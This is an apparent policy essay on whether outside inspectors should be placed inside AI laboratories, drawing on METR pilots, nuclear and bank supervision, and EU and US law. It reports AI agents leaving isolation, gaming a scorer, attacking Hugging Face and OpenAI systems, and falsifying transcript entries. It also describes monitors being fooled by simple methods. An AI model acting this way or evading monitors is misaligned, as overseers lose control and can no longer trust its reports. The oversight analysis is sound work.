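If the firm knows the dates of the visits, it cheats in another week, and q falls to zero. If the violation leaves a trace in the logs, a visiting team may find it months later, and the resident loses much of his advantage. Nine surprise visits a year would raise q to almost 14 per cent, enough to deter this firm without a resident. A resident who has grown too friendly with the firm may notice so little that his detection rate drops below the 12.5 per cent needed to deter it.

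Visits work much better against long-lasting violations. If the team makes one surprise visit each quarter and the firm breaks the rule for a whole quarter, that quarter's visit will take place during the violation.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a violation within one week | Chance of catching one that lasts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Four surprise visits a year, 80% detection rate | 6% | 80% |
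| Resident with a new 20% chance every week | 20% | 95% |
| Resident with a 20% chance overall, who misses the same things every week | 20% | 20% |

Real resident inspectors probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. An inspector often misses something because he lacks the expertise or is looking in the wrong place, and another week on site doesn't fix either problem. A visiting team of specialists might find what he missed. Residents are therefore most useful against brief violations, and a regulator worried about long ones would want visits as well.

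The game also leaves out accidents, the kind of failure AI companies had in 2026. A firm can be deterred only from something it chooses to do, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. To prevent accidents, an inspector has to find the weakness before the models do. Even when a firm does choose to break a rule, the outsiders working in laboratories today cannot fine it, so the penalty is mostly embarrassment.

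### One person at Anthropic for three weeks

The first pilot, in March 2026, was a search for such weaknesses. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to METR, an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. With access to the live systems, the tester found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Some agent activity was not monitored at all, and fairly simple methods could reliably fool the monitors.

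That is a good result for three weeks of work by one person. But it gives little indication of how many weaknesses remained, since the tester might have found most of them or only the easy ones. The exercise tested only part of the monitoring, and METR's account does not cover what happens after an alarm goes off. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages at which software summarises a warning and a person reviews it. Even a monitor that catches everything is of little use if nobody reads its warnings until a week later. Findings like these also go out of date quickly, because the company keeps changing the systems.

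### Three people at OpenAI for six days

The second pilot followed the Hugging Face incident. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models under reduced safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were supposed to work in isolation began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

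OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and the company's discovery that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A resident inspector probably wouldn't have raised the alarm, since OpenAI's own staff were in the building and missed the attack. The inspector's best chance would have been to ask earlier which tests the monitors covered.

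OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for a planned two days on site at the end of July. The team asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together and came back for two days in early August to find out. After noting in its second report that the data was incomplete, the team returned for two more days in mid-August.

Those return trips increased the team's collection from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected the first set by searching for signs of intrusion, while the full collection covered nearly all the agents that had used the main message board during the period. If the investigators had gone home after two days as planned, they would have studied only the first set. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

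The Decoder, drawing on Hugging Face's forensic work, had described an attempt by the agents to steal test solutions. After studying the agents' written reasoning in the transcripts, METR concluded instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the motive.

The team also learned that the records were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made some entries misrepresent what they had done. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

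The investigation had severe limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own infrastructure, and its plans for fixing the problem. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to the systems that held it. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also admits to a conflict of interest, because it wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Leicht complains that evaluators got "all of six days" and then had to explain in public what they had not been allowed to do.

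Charnock and colleagues accept that both pilots were short, small and narrow, and they recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They would start by assessing the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as their developers intend. An evaluator who already knew the systems and had a signed contract could also start investigating an incident immediately. Charnock and colleagues judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the loss of secrecy, the legal risk and the staff time. This is a reasonable reading of the pilots, but the only burden the pilots measured was some of the computing.

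### Whether logs could replace people

One objection to placing inspectors on site is that most of what they would learn is in the logs, which they could read remotely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's leading companies during an agreed slowdown. Inspectors would have read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and records of computer use, and would see as much as the company's head of security. The article argues that this would be simple to arrange, since most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments.

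The OpenAI pilot gives this objection some support. The investigators relied mainly on messages and transcripts, which the company could have let them study remotely. In the inspection game, too, someone who reads complete logs all year counts as a resident, wherever they work. Charnock and colleagues concede that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee.

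But the logs were incomplete. The investigators estimate they had slightly over 90 per cent of the relevant message-board activity, and they learned about some of the gaps by questioning the people who had assembled the data. Logs also miss decisions that nobody writes down, such as an agreement over lunch to skip a test. The AI Frontiers proposal itself includes people on site to question employees and inspect equipment. No remote team did the same job alongside either pilot, so it is unknown how much of the pilots' findings depended on being on site.

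AI Frontiers puts too much confidence in logs. It compares hiding an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. That may be right for the largest runs, which tie up huge numbers of chips, but it looks doubtful for smaller activities, since OpenAI had all of its own logs in July and still took at least a week to recognise its own agents.

### Too much for a few people to read

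A resident team may also be far too small. METR moved a team of six into Anthropic in October, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services and might benefit from demand for more auditing, but his complaint is hard to dismiss because Apollo Research, which does this work itself, concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can feasibly learn.

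There is more text to read than Krell suggests, because both agents and employees produce it. Many of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At a cautious average of one million tokens each, the transcripts contain about a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read the transcripts from this one incident.

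The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators spot-checked what they could and expect that other errors remain. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

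Another difficulty was that the agents doing the reading were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

Inspectors can be useful without reading everything. In the inspection game, noticing one violation in eight is enough to deter the firm. Inspectors can take samples, concentrate on the riskiest activity, and test the company's monitors instead of replacing them, as METR's tester did in March. They could also use another developer's model to check the company's work, though a company worried about trade secrets may not want a rival's model reading its logs.

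## How resident inspection has worked in nuclear power and banking

American nuclear plants have had government inspectors on site since 1978, and each of the largest American banks has a team of government supervisors assigned only to it. Both arrangements are far larger and older than anything at an AI laboratory, but both have failed badly while officials were on site or already knew of the problem. Economists have also measured whether official scrutiny changes what firms do.

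### The resident inspector's job

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, inherited a system of visiting inspectors. They worked from five offices and spent about 25 per cent of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, a review from the early years of the resident programme. A trial that began in June 1974 placed two inspectors where they could cover four sites. After a study of the trial in 1977, the commissioners approved resident inspectors and began with 20 sites. The programme was not a response to the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened in 1979.

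Each plant now has at least two residents, and the NRC has put the total at about 150, including some at fuel plants and construction sites. Residents start the day in the control room, where they read the operators' log and ask about the state of the reactor. They attend the managers' meeting on the day's work and report to their regional office. After that they set their own priorities. They might watch a pump test, walk through part of the plant, or read the plant's records of faults to see whether anyone fixed them. Employees can bring them safety concerns. Specialists from the regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering more closely.

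Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have strong legal rights. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) requires a plant to give them a free, private office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. FindLaw's January 2025 text has the same terms. Amodei's promise of "employee-like access" sounds much like this rule, but nuclear operators are legally required to comply.

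Resident inspectors are not always on site. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) allows fuel plants with a single resident to go up to 10 working days in a row without cover, up from six before June 2025. It also has residents spend at least 50 hours a year on site late at night, at weekends or on holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern.

If a resident notices that a backup pump keeps failing its tests, he tells the operators, who must fix any breach of the rules, however small. He then decides whether the problem is "more than minor", the threshold for writing it up. If it is, the NRC rates it green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness, and posts it on its website. For reactor equipment, the colour normally depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and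 an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. The ratings feed into an "action matrix", which sets how much extra oversight the plant gets, so a resident with a serious finding doesn't have to argue each time that the agency should respond.

### Dedicated teams at the largest banks

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These staff spent most of their time reading reports, some of which the banks submitted daily. They also met people throughout the bank, from directors to business specialists, and asked them how they had decided to accept particular risks.

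These supervisors mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks well, and leave the management to the bank. If the figures look misleading, or a question is especially important, they examine the underlying data. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that supervisors, by concentrating on each bank separately, had missed the risks that banks posed to one another. Supervisors responded by reviewing single subjects across several banks more often, and by running stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis.

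| | Nuclear plants | Largest banks | AI laboratories in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | At least two residents per plant, plus visiting teams | 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff per bank in 2014 | Six METR employees at Anthropic |
| Source of their access | Federal rules that bind every licence holder | Federal banking law | A contract with the company |
| Findings | Mostly public, with a colour for seriousness | Mostly confidential | Public reports, subject to agreed redactions |
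| If the firm does nothing | Extra inspections, fines or an order to shut down | Restrictions, fines or formal orders | Publicity, if the contract allows it |

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

Both systems are shrinking. On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes to its inspections. Together with other changes from 2025 and a parallel plan for security, these cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors had been getting 2,012 hours a year from residents and visiting teams combined, and would now get about 1,250. Each plant keeps its two residents, who take over some of the visiting teams' work. Inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

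Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that NRC staff had proposed an annual engineering inspection, but the commissioners decided on one every three years. They also halved the team that checks whether plants correct their own faults, from four people to two, and cut its visits from every two years to every three. Inspections of that subject had produced more findings than those of any other. In future the agency's staff can change the programme without a vote by the commissioners, and some notices of these changes may not be public.

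A vote on 3 April 2026 cut the resources for security inspections by about half. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop staging mock attacks on plants and will instead watch an exercise that each operator runs. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that this phases out independent tests that Congress required after the September 2001 attacks.

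The NRC's staff had a serious case for cutting back inspection. Their *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) shows that the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, while inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the rate of 2000 to 2004. The staff conclude that the plants' record justifies lighter inspection, though they concede that they cannot calculate exactly how many hours effective oversight requires. The figures are also consistent with steady inspection having helped make the plants safer. Because every plant was inspected throughout, it is impossible to tell from the trend alone whether it did.

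Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff in October 2025 that her division would shrink by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. In new principles published the next month, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documentation. That might stop examiners from wasting time on paperwork, but it could also make them slower to object to a badly run bank that is still making money.

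### Whether examination changes what firms do

The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche used a natural experiment from the 1980s to study how less frequent examinations affected savings and loan lenders, also called thrifts. In 1983 the federal office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went along, and examinations became much less frequent until the office could rebuild. Because the move was not a response to the thrifts' behavior, Kandrac and Schlusche could compare them with thrifts elsewhere. The thrifts with fewer examinations grew faster, took more risks and cost more when they failed.

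This is good evidence that firms behave worse when they know that no examiner is coming. It is weaker evidence about permanent presence, since the office that disappeared sent examiners out to firms rather than stationing them there. Texas had a property boom and bust in those years, whose effects are hard to remove entirely from the comparison. Thrifts also had unusually strong reasons to take risks, because federal insurance covered their depositors if the investments failed.

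Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, then economists at the New York Fed, studied how supervisors divide their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, even when they are no bigger than banks that rank lower in another district. Hirtle and colleagues matched these top-ranked banks with similar lower-ranked ones and found that the banks with more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, with no loss of growth or profit. That should slightly reassure AI companies that fear supervision would slow them down. But the very largest banks have no close match in another district, so the study provides the least evidence about the banks with the biggest supervisory teams. It also measures all hours of supervision, whether or not they are spent on site.

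The study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson had the strongest design, because California's workplace safety agency had chosen some inspections at random. It compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. These were single visits, so the study supports inspection in general but gives no reason to prefer resident inspectors.

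Nobody could repeat that study with catastrophes at AI companies. If six companies averaged one serious incident each per year and inspectors prevented a tenth of them, the yearly total would fall from 6 to 5.4 on average, but chance alone would move it up or down by two or three. Assuming the incidents are independent, researchers would need more than a century of data from before inspections began, and as much from after, to be reasonably sure of an effect that small. If inspectors halved the number of incidents, about four years of data from each period would be enough. Researchers would do better to count smaller failures, such as alarms that nobody read, as the NRC does with events that could have led to an accident.

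The closest evidence on the effect of inspectors' presence comes from research on bank examiners. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research that found examiners' ratings contain information missing from public data, and that on-site examinations and physical proximity make the ratings more informative. The Bank Policy Institute represents large banks, which have little reason to exaggerate the value of on-site examiners.

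### Davis-Besse: inspectors on site who missed the damage

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors while acid ate a hole in the lid of its reactor. The lid is a steel dome more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless-steel lining. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it so that operators can move the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel quickly if the water leaks and the acid becomes concentrated.

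By 1999 there were signs of a leak. Boric acid was clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and workers had to clean the air coolers repeatedly. The resident inspectors knew about both problems but did not connect them with the lid. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. They left some of the deposits in place, and the company, FirstEnergy, restarted the reactor.

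In August 2001, after inspections at another plant had found dangerous cracks in nozzles, the NRC asked plants of the same kind about the condition of their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to delay its inspection until a shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

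In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. The acid had corroded through the thick steel, leaving only the lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The lining was less than half an inch thick and wasn't designed for that purpose. In 2004 Congress's audit office concluded that the NRC should have found or prevented the corrosion, and that the agency's inspections and ratings had given it an inaccurate picture of the plant.

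The residents had been on site throughout, so more days there would not have helped much. They could see the lid only when the reactor was shut down, and they did not recognise what the clogged filters meant. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its past inspections of the lid. The warning that eventually led someone to look at the lid came from comparing plants across the country, which is hard for a resident whose detailed knowledge is of one plant.

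Inspectors can lack expertise for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a new graduate whom the NRC trained on one of the two main types of American reactor and then posted to a plant of the other type, even though a course on the right type was running at the same time. An AI inspector trained on one company's tools and then moved to another company might be just as unprepared.

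### Silicon Valley Bank: supervisors who knew and were slow

Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, starts from the three large American banks that failed in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was the first of them, and the Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published that April, gives unusual detail about what its supervisors knew:

- Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, the bank's parent company tripled in size, from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Insurance did not cover most of the deposits.
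- In 2021 the Federal Reserve moved the bank into its group for larger firms, with a new team. That autumn the team found basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for coping with large withdrawals, and issued six findings.
- In the summer of 2022 supervisors lowered the bank's rating for management and began to prepare an enforcement agreement. They had not finished it when the bank failed.
- In November 2022 they told the bank that they intended to issue a finding about how it modelled interest-rate risk. They had not issued it when the bank failed.
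- On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold, and said that it needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, wrote that supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank was and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they found. Such findings are confidential, so depositors could not see how many there were.

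According to Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute, research finds that supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail. Intervening earlier lowers the cost of the failures but also reduces lending, so supervisors may hesitate for economic reasons as well as out of timidity.

In the inspection game described earlier, a firm changes its behaviour only if it expects a penalty when the inspector catches it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many problems, but the bank faced almost no penalty for them before March 2023. The supervisory process took months, while the run on the bank took two days. Events at an AI company could move as quickly, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days in July. A supervisor who needs seven months to draft an agreement would be too slow to help.

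### Whether AI companies meet the conditions for supervision

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by the lawyer Peter Wills, makes the main case for treating frontier developers more like banks. Wills uses "supervision" to mean giving officials wide powers to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Under this proposal, Parliament or Congress would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless the companies accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff. They might begin by spreading good safety practices from one company to another, and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found serious danger.

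Bennett, a GovAI fellow and former political philosopher, builds on this argument. He observes that continuous supervision by officials dedicated to one firm is rare because it is expensive. He argues that it makes sense when the stakes are high, conditions change quickly, outsiders struggle to understand the firms, and there are few firms to cover. He also thinks it suits industries that are good at gaming fixed rules. His claim that it exists only in nuclear power and finance is slightly overstated if having inspectors on site is enough to count, since federal inspectors also work in American slaughterhouses.

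The number of frontier AI companies is easily small enough for resident inspection. Bennett counts between three and six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear plants. He expects the number to grow as abilities become cheaper to reproduce, but for the next few years assigning a team to each company would be affordable. An American supervisor would, however, have no authority over laboratories in China.

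AI models are also clearly changing quickly, and an examination tied to release dates would miss the months when labs use them internally before release. This speed is a reason to want continuous supervision, but, as with Silicon Valley Bank, it also makes it doubtful that supervisors will keep up.

AI companies are opaque, and supervision can narrow the gap between what they know and what officials know. But officials can't get an explanation of a model by demanding documents, because the company's own engineers don't have one. Reactors are complicated, but engineers designed them and can explain what each part is for.

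The condition about stakes depends most on forecasts. The break-ins of 2026 were serious but did far less damage than a banking crisis or a large nuclear accident. Bennett assumes that the risks from AI are at least comparable. Wills concedes that many of the worst risks are speculative, and argues that supervision suits this situation because officials can watch and learn before they impose strict rules. That is a good argument for letting officials gather information, but a weaker one for giving them broad powers to intervene, which his critics would expect them to use arbitrarily.

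In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets a stricter test. Governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, if the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and if supervision could work. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because hardly anyone has tried the alternatives. Licensed auditors might be good enough, or they might depend too much on the companies that pay them.

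Bennett qualifies his own method by noting that nuclear power and banking may be intensively supervised partly because accidents and bank runs frighten voters, so the existence of that supervision doesn't prove it was the right choice.

### No agreed measure of safety

The main difference between AI and both industries is that AI has no accepted measure of how safe a model is. When a backup pump fails at a reactor, engineers can estimate how much the failure raised the chance of damage to the core, and that estimate determines the colour of the finding. Bank examiners can compare capital with possible losses. If an AI inspector found that a company's monitors ignore 5 per cent of what its agents do, nobody could say whether that raised the yearly risk of a disaster by one in a million or one in a hundred, so the inspector could not tell whether to rate the finding green or red.

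Until 2000 the NRC graded plants without firm measures, under a system that people considered inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. The colours and thresholds meant to fix this still left room for disagreement, and regional offices recorded such different numbers of minor findings that the agency had to retrain its inspectors. If nuclear inspectors can disagree that much about physical equipment for which they have decades of data, AI inspectors will probably disagree more, and companies will find it easy to dispute findings they dislike.

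Bennett accepts the difference but thinks it strengthens his argument, because fixed rules need agreed measures even more than a supervisor's judgement does. He is right about fixed rules, but relying on judgement can delay action. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had established measures and legal powers but still spent months building a case.

For some years, AI supervisors would do best to concentrate on questions that don't require a measure of overall safety. They can check whether the monitors were running, how long alarms went unread, and whether the company did what its published safety plan promised. Bank supervisors already work largely this way. This approach would catch carelessness, but it would do much less to detect a dangerous model at a company that follows all of its own procedures.

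### Whether the inspector needs a desk

Bennett thinks people pay too much attention to where inspectors sit. A nuclear inspector has to be near the pumps and valves, but a bank supervisor can get nearly everything he needs remotely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, has kept staff permanently in large banks' offices, while British regulators generally have not. Bennett expects AI inspection to resemble bank supervision, with officials visiting the company's offices mainly to study a model's internals closely, so that the weights never leave the building.

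The research on proximity suggests that he slightly undervalues presence, and METR found data on its second and third visits to OpenAI that it had missed on its first. His order of priorities still seems right. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had offices inside the gates but missed the hole in the reactor lid. An official with a desk at an AI company but no right to see its training records or logs would be in a worse position than they were.

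## What the law lets officials demand, and where it stops them

None of the main AI laws in force in the United States or the European Union lets officials work permanently inside a laboratory. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. It can order a company to give it access to a model's weights and source code, but it has no clear right to enter the building where they are stored. American states mostly require companies to file reports. Congress could go further and could probably place officials on site under the Constitution, but constitutional limits would restrict some of the freedom that makes resident inspectors useful.

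| Law or agreement | What officials may demand | Entry to premises | Maximum penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Documents, answers and access to the model; afterwards, changes to the model or its withdrawal from sale | None in these articles | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 69 | Records, explanations of algorithms, answers from staff | Yes, at the largest online platforms and search engines | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties |
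| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | None | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing from developers; both laws concern auditors | None | None for developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
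| White House Accord | Nothing that a court would enforce | None | None |

### What the European Commission can order

The Commission can proceed in three steps against the maker of a general-purpose model. It starts by demanding documents and information under Article 91. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can fine a company that does not answer or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, or it wants to investigate a "systemic risk" from one of the most capable models, the Commission can test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then require the company to fix the model, restrict it or take it off the European market. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026.

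The European Commission can order access to a company's AI model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, says that this access may cover the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and may include every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also let officials inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. American developers have offered similar access by contract to evaluators they chose.

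The regulation also addresses some ways of complying in name only. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection, so that a company can't satisfy the order with one too slow for serious testing. It can also require the company to stop logging the Commission's tests. That keeps the company from learning the questions and training the model to answer them, though it also removes a record that could help trace a leak.

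In return, Article 78 of the Act binds the Commission to confidentiality. Officials must protect trade secrets, including source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts take on similar duties and must have adequate security before the Commission appoints them. When judging their independence, the Commission considers any contracts they had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models are also the most likely to have had such contracts.

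A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach.

The biggest gap is internal use, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so that model would probably have fallen outside the Commission's powers. The Commission would have had a much better case if OpenAI had sold a product built on the model.

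### Whether Europe's officials can enter

The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to models and source code, but gives nobody a right to enter premises or question staff. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does grant these powers. Its Article 69, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, lets officials enter a company's offices, copy its records, seal rooms, question employees and require explanations of its algorithms. If the company resists, the host country must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge to approve the use of force, the judge can check that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary.

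Google and Meta run platforms large enough for that article to apply, so the Commission could already enter their European offices. But the inspection would have to concern the platform, so officials who wanted to see how Google trained a language model would first need to connect the training to a service such as its search engine.

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't authorize on-site inspections, but other parts of the Act may. *What to expect during dawn raids* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) grouped the Act, then still a draft, with the laws that allow such inspections. As passed in 2024, the Act gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, the powers of a product-safety authority over any system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An older EU regulation lets such authorities make unannounced visits and enter business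 premises. A chatbot built this way is covered, so the Commission may be able to inspect the company on site. This legal basis would be contestable for inspecting a training run, and weaker still for inspecting a model that only employees use.

A power to enter premises would also help European regulators less than it might seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States, where no European police force can open a door for an inspector. An order for access under Article 92 works wherever the company keeps its model, because a company that refuses risks a fine and the loss of its European customers. The Commission therefore has little practical choice but to share Bennett's view that an inspector's desk matters less than access to records.

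### What American states can demand

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) summary of the bill. The developers also assess whether their internal use of models could cause a catastrophe and, under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, send the state confidential summaries of those assessments. Officials don't receive the logs or test results behind the summaries, and they have no right under SB 53 to inspect them on site.

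*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as letting companies design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. So far, California must take far more on trust than it can verify. A false report might come to light through a whistleblower, whom the law protects, or through an incident too public to hide. The guide recommends that California strengthen its capacity for outside assessment. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks in the RAISE Act and SB 315. New York puts its new oversight office inside the department that examines the state's banks, but AI companies will have to submit filings to the office without facing the open-ended examination that banks accept.

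California's penalties are small for companies of this size. In the inspection game described earlier, the firm gained $50 million by breaking a rule, so a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if officials were certain to catch it. The European maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a firm with a turnover of $50 billion. A fine that large would deter the same firm if the chance of detection were just over 3 per cent. The real difference in deterrence is probably smaller, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and firms also care about their reputations.

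The state may learn more about a single laboratory by suing it than it would under SB 53. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Each side in a civil case can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. California's rules also let one side demand entry to the other's property to inspect and test what is there, although a judge can refuse or restrict the visit. But officials would learn only about the matters in dispute, and long after the events.

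SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the registry of auditors, deal with who does the checking, and neither gives anyone a right of access to a laboratory. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its scheme as voluntary. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, state officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on the registry.

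### What California's experts said about embedding

In an executive order of 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on several proposals. One would make frontier developers "embed a designated independent verification organization onsite in their labs", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

California's plan, published on 18 November, seems to require companies to give evaluators access but leave open whether evaluators would work on site. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies should have to undergo independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment. CalMatters' list of the main recommendations includes licences for auditors, which the state could revoke, but no duty for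 companies to give auditors a workspace on site. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and openly campaigns for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need, and that the state would see their findings unredacted.

Under such a law, an evaluator might well insist on working at the company, since full access to people is hard to arrange from elsewhere, but the evaluator would have to show that the job required it. The company would have to prove that it was following the rules. If it could not, a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did.

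The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies rather than letting companies hire their own. This would change outside evaluators' position more than a rule about where they do their work, because an evaluator appointed by the state has less reason to worry about whether the company will invite them back.

All this is still advice. Legislators return on 7 December, and by default a bill they pass in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds vote in both houses, they could make it take effect as soon as it is signed. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, though Wiblin warns that the higher threshold would make the strongest rules harder to pass. Legislators could also pass a law by simple majority in a special session, and it would take effect about three months after the session ended. The incoming governor, Xavier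 Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The Accord and the proposals in Congress

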